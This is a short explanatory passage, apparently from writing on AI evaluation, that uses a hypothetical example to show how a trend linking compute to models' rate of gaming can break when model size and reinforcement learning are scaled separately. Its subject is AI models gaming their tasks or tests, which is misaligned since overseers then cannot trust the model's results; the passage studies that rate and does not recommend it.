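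Even a perfect correlation between compute and gaming can break down when developers change how they scale their models. Suppose a model's gaming rate falls by 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in its size and rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. If developers increase both tenfold in every generation, gaming rises by 5 points each time, and compute predicts it exactly. If a developer then increases only size tenfold, the rate falls by 5 points, although compute still rises and the old trend predicts more gaming. If the developer instead increases only reinforcement learning tenfold, the rate rises by 10 points. Data from the earlier generations could not reveal these separate effects, because size and reinforcement learning had always increased together.
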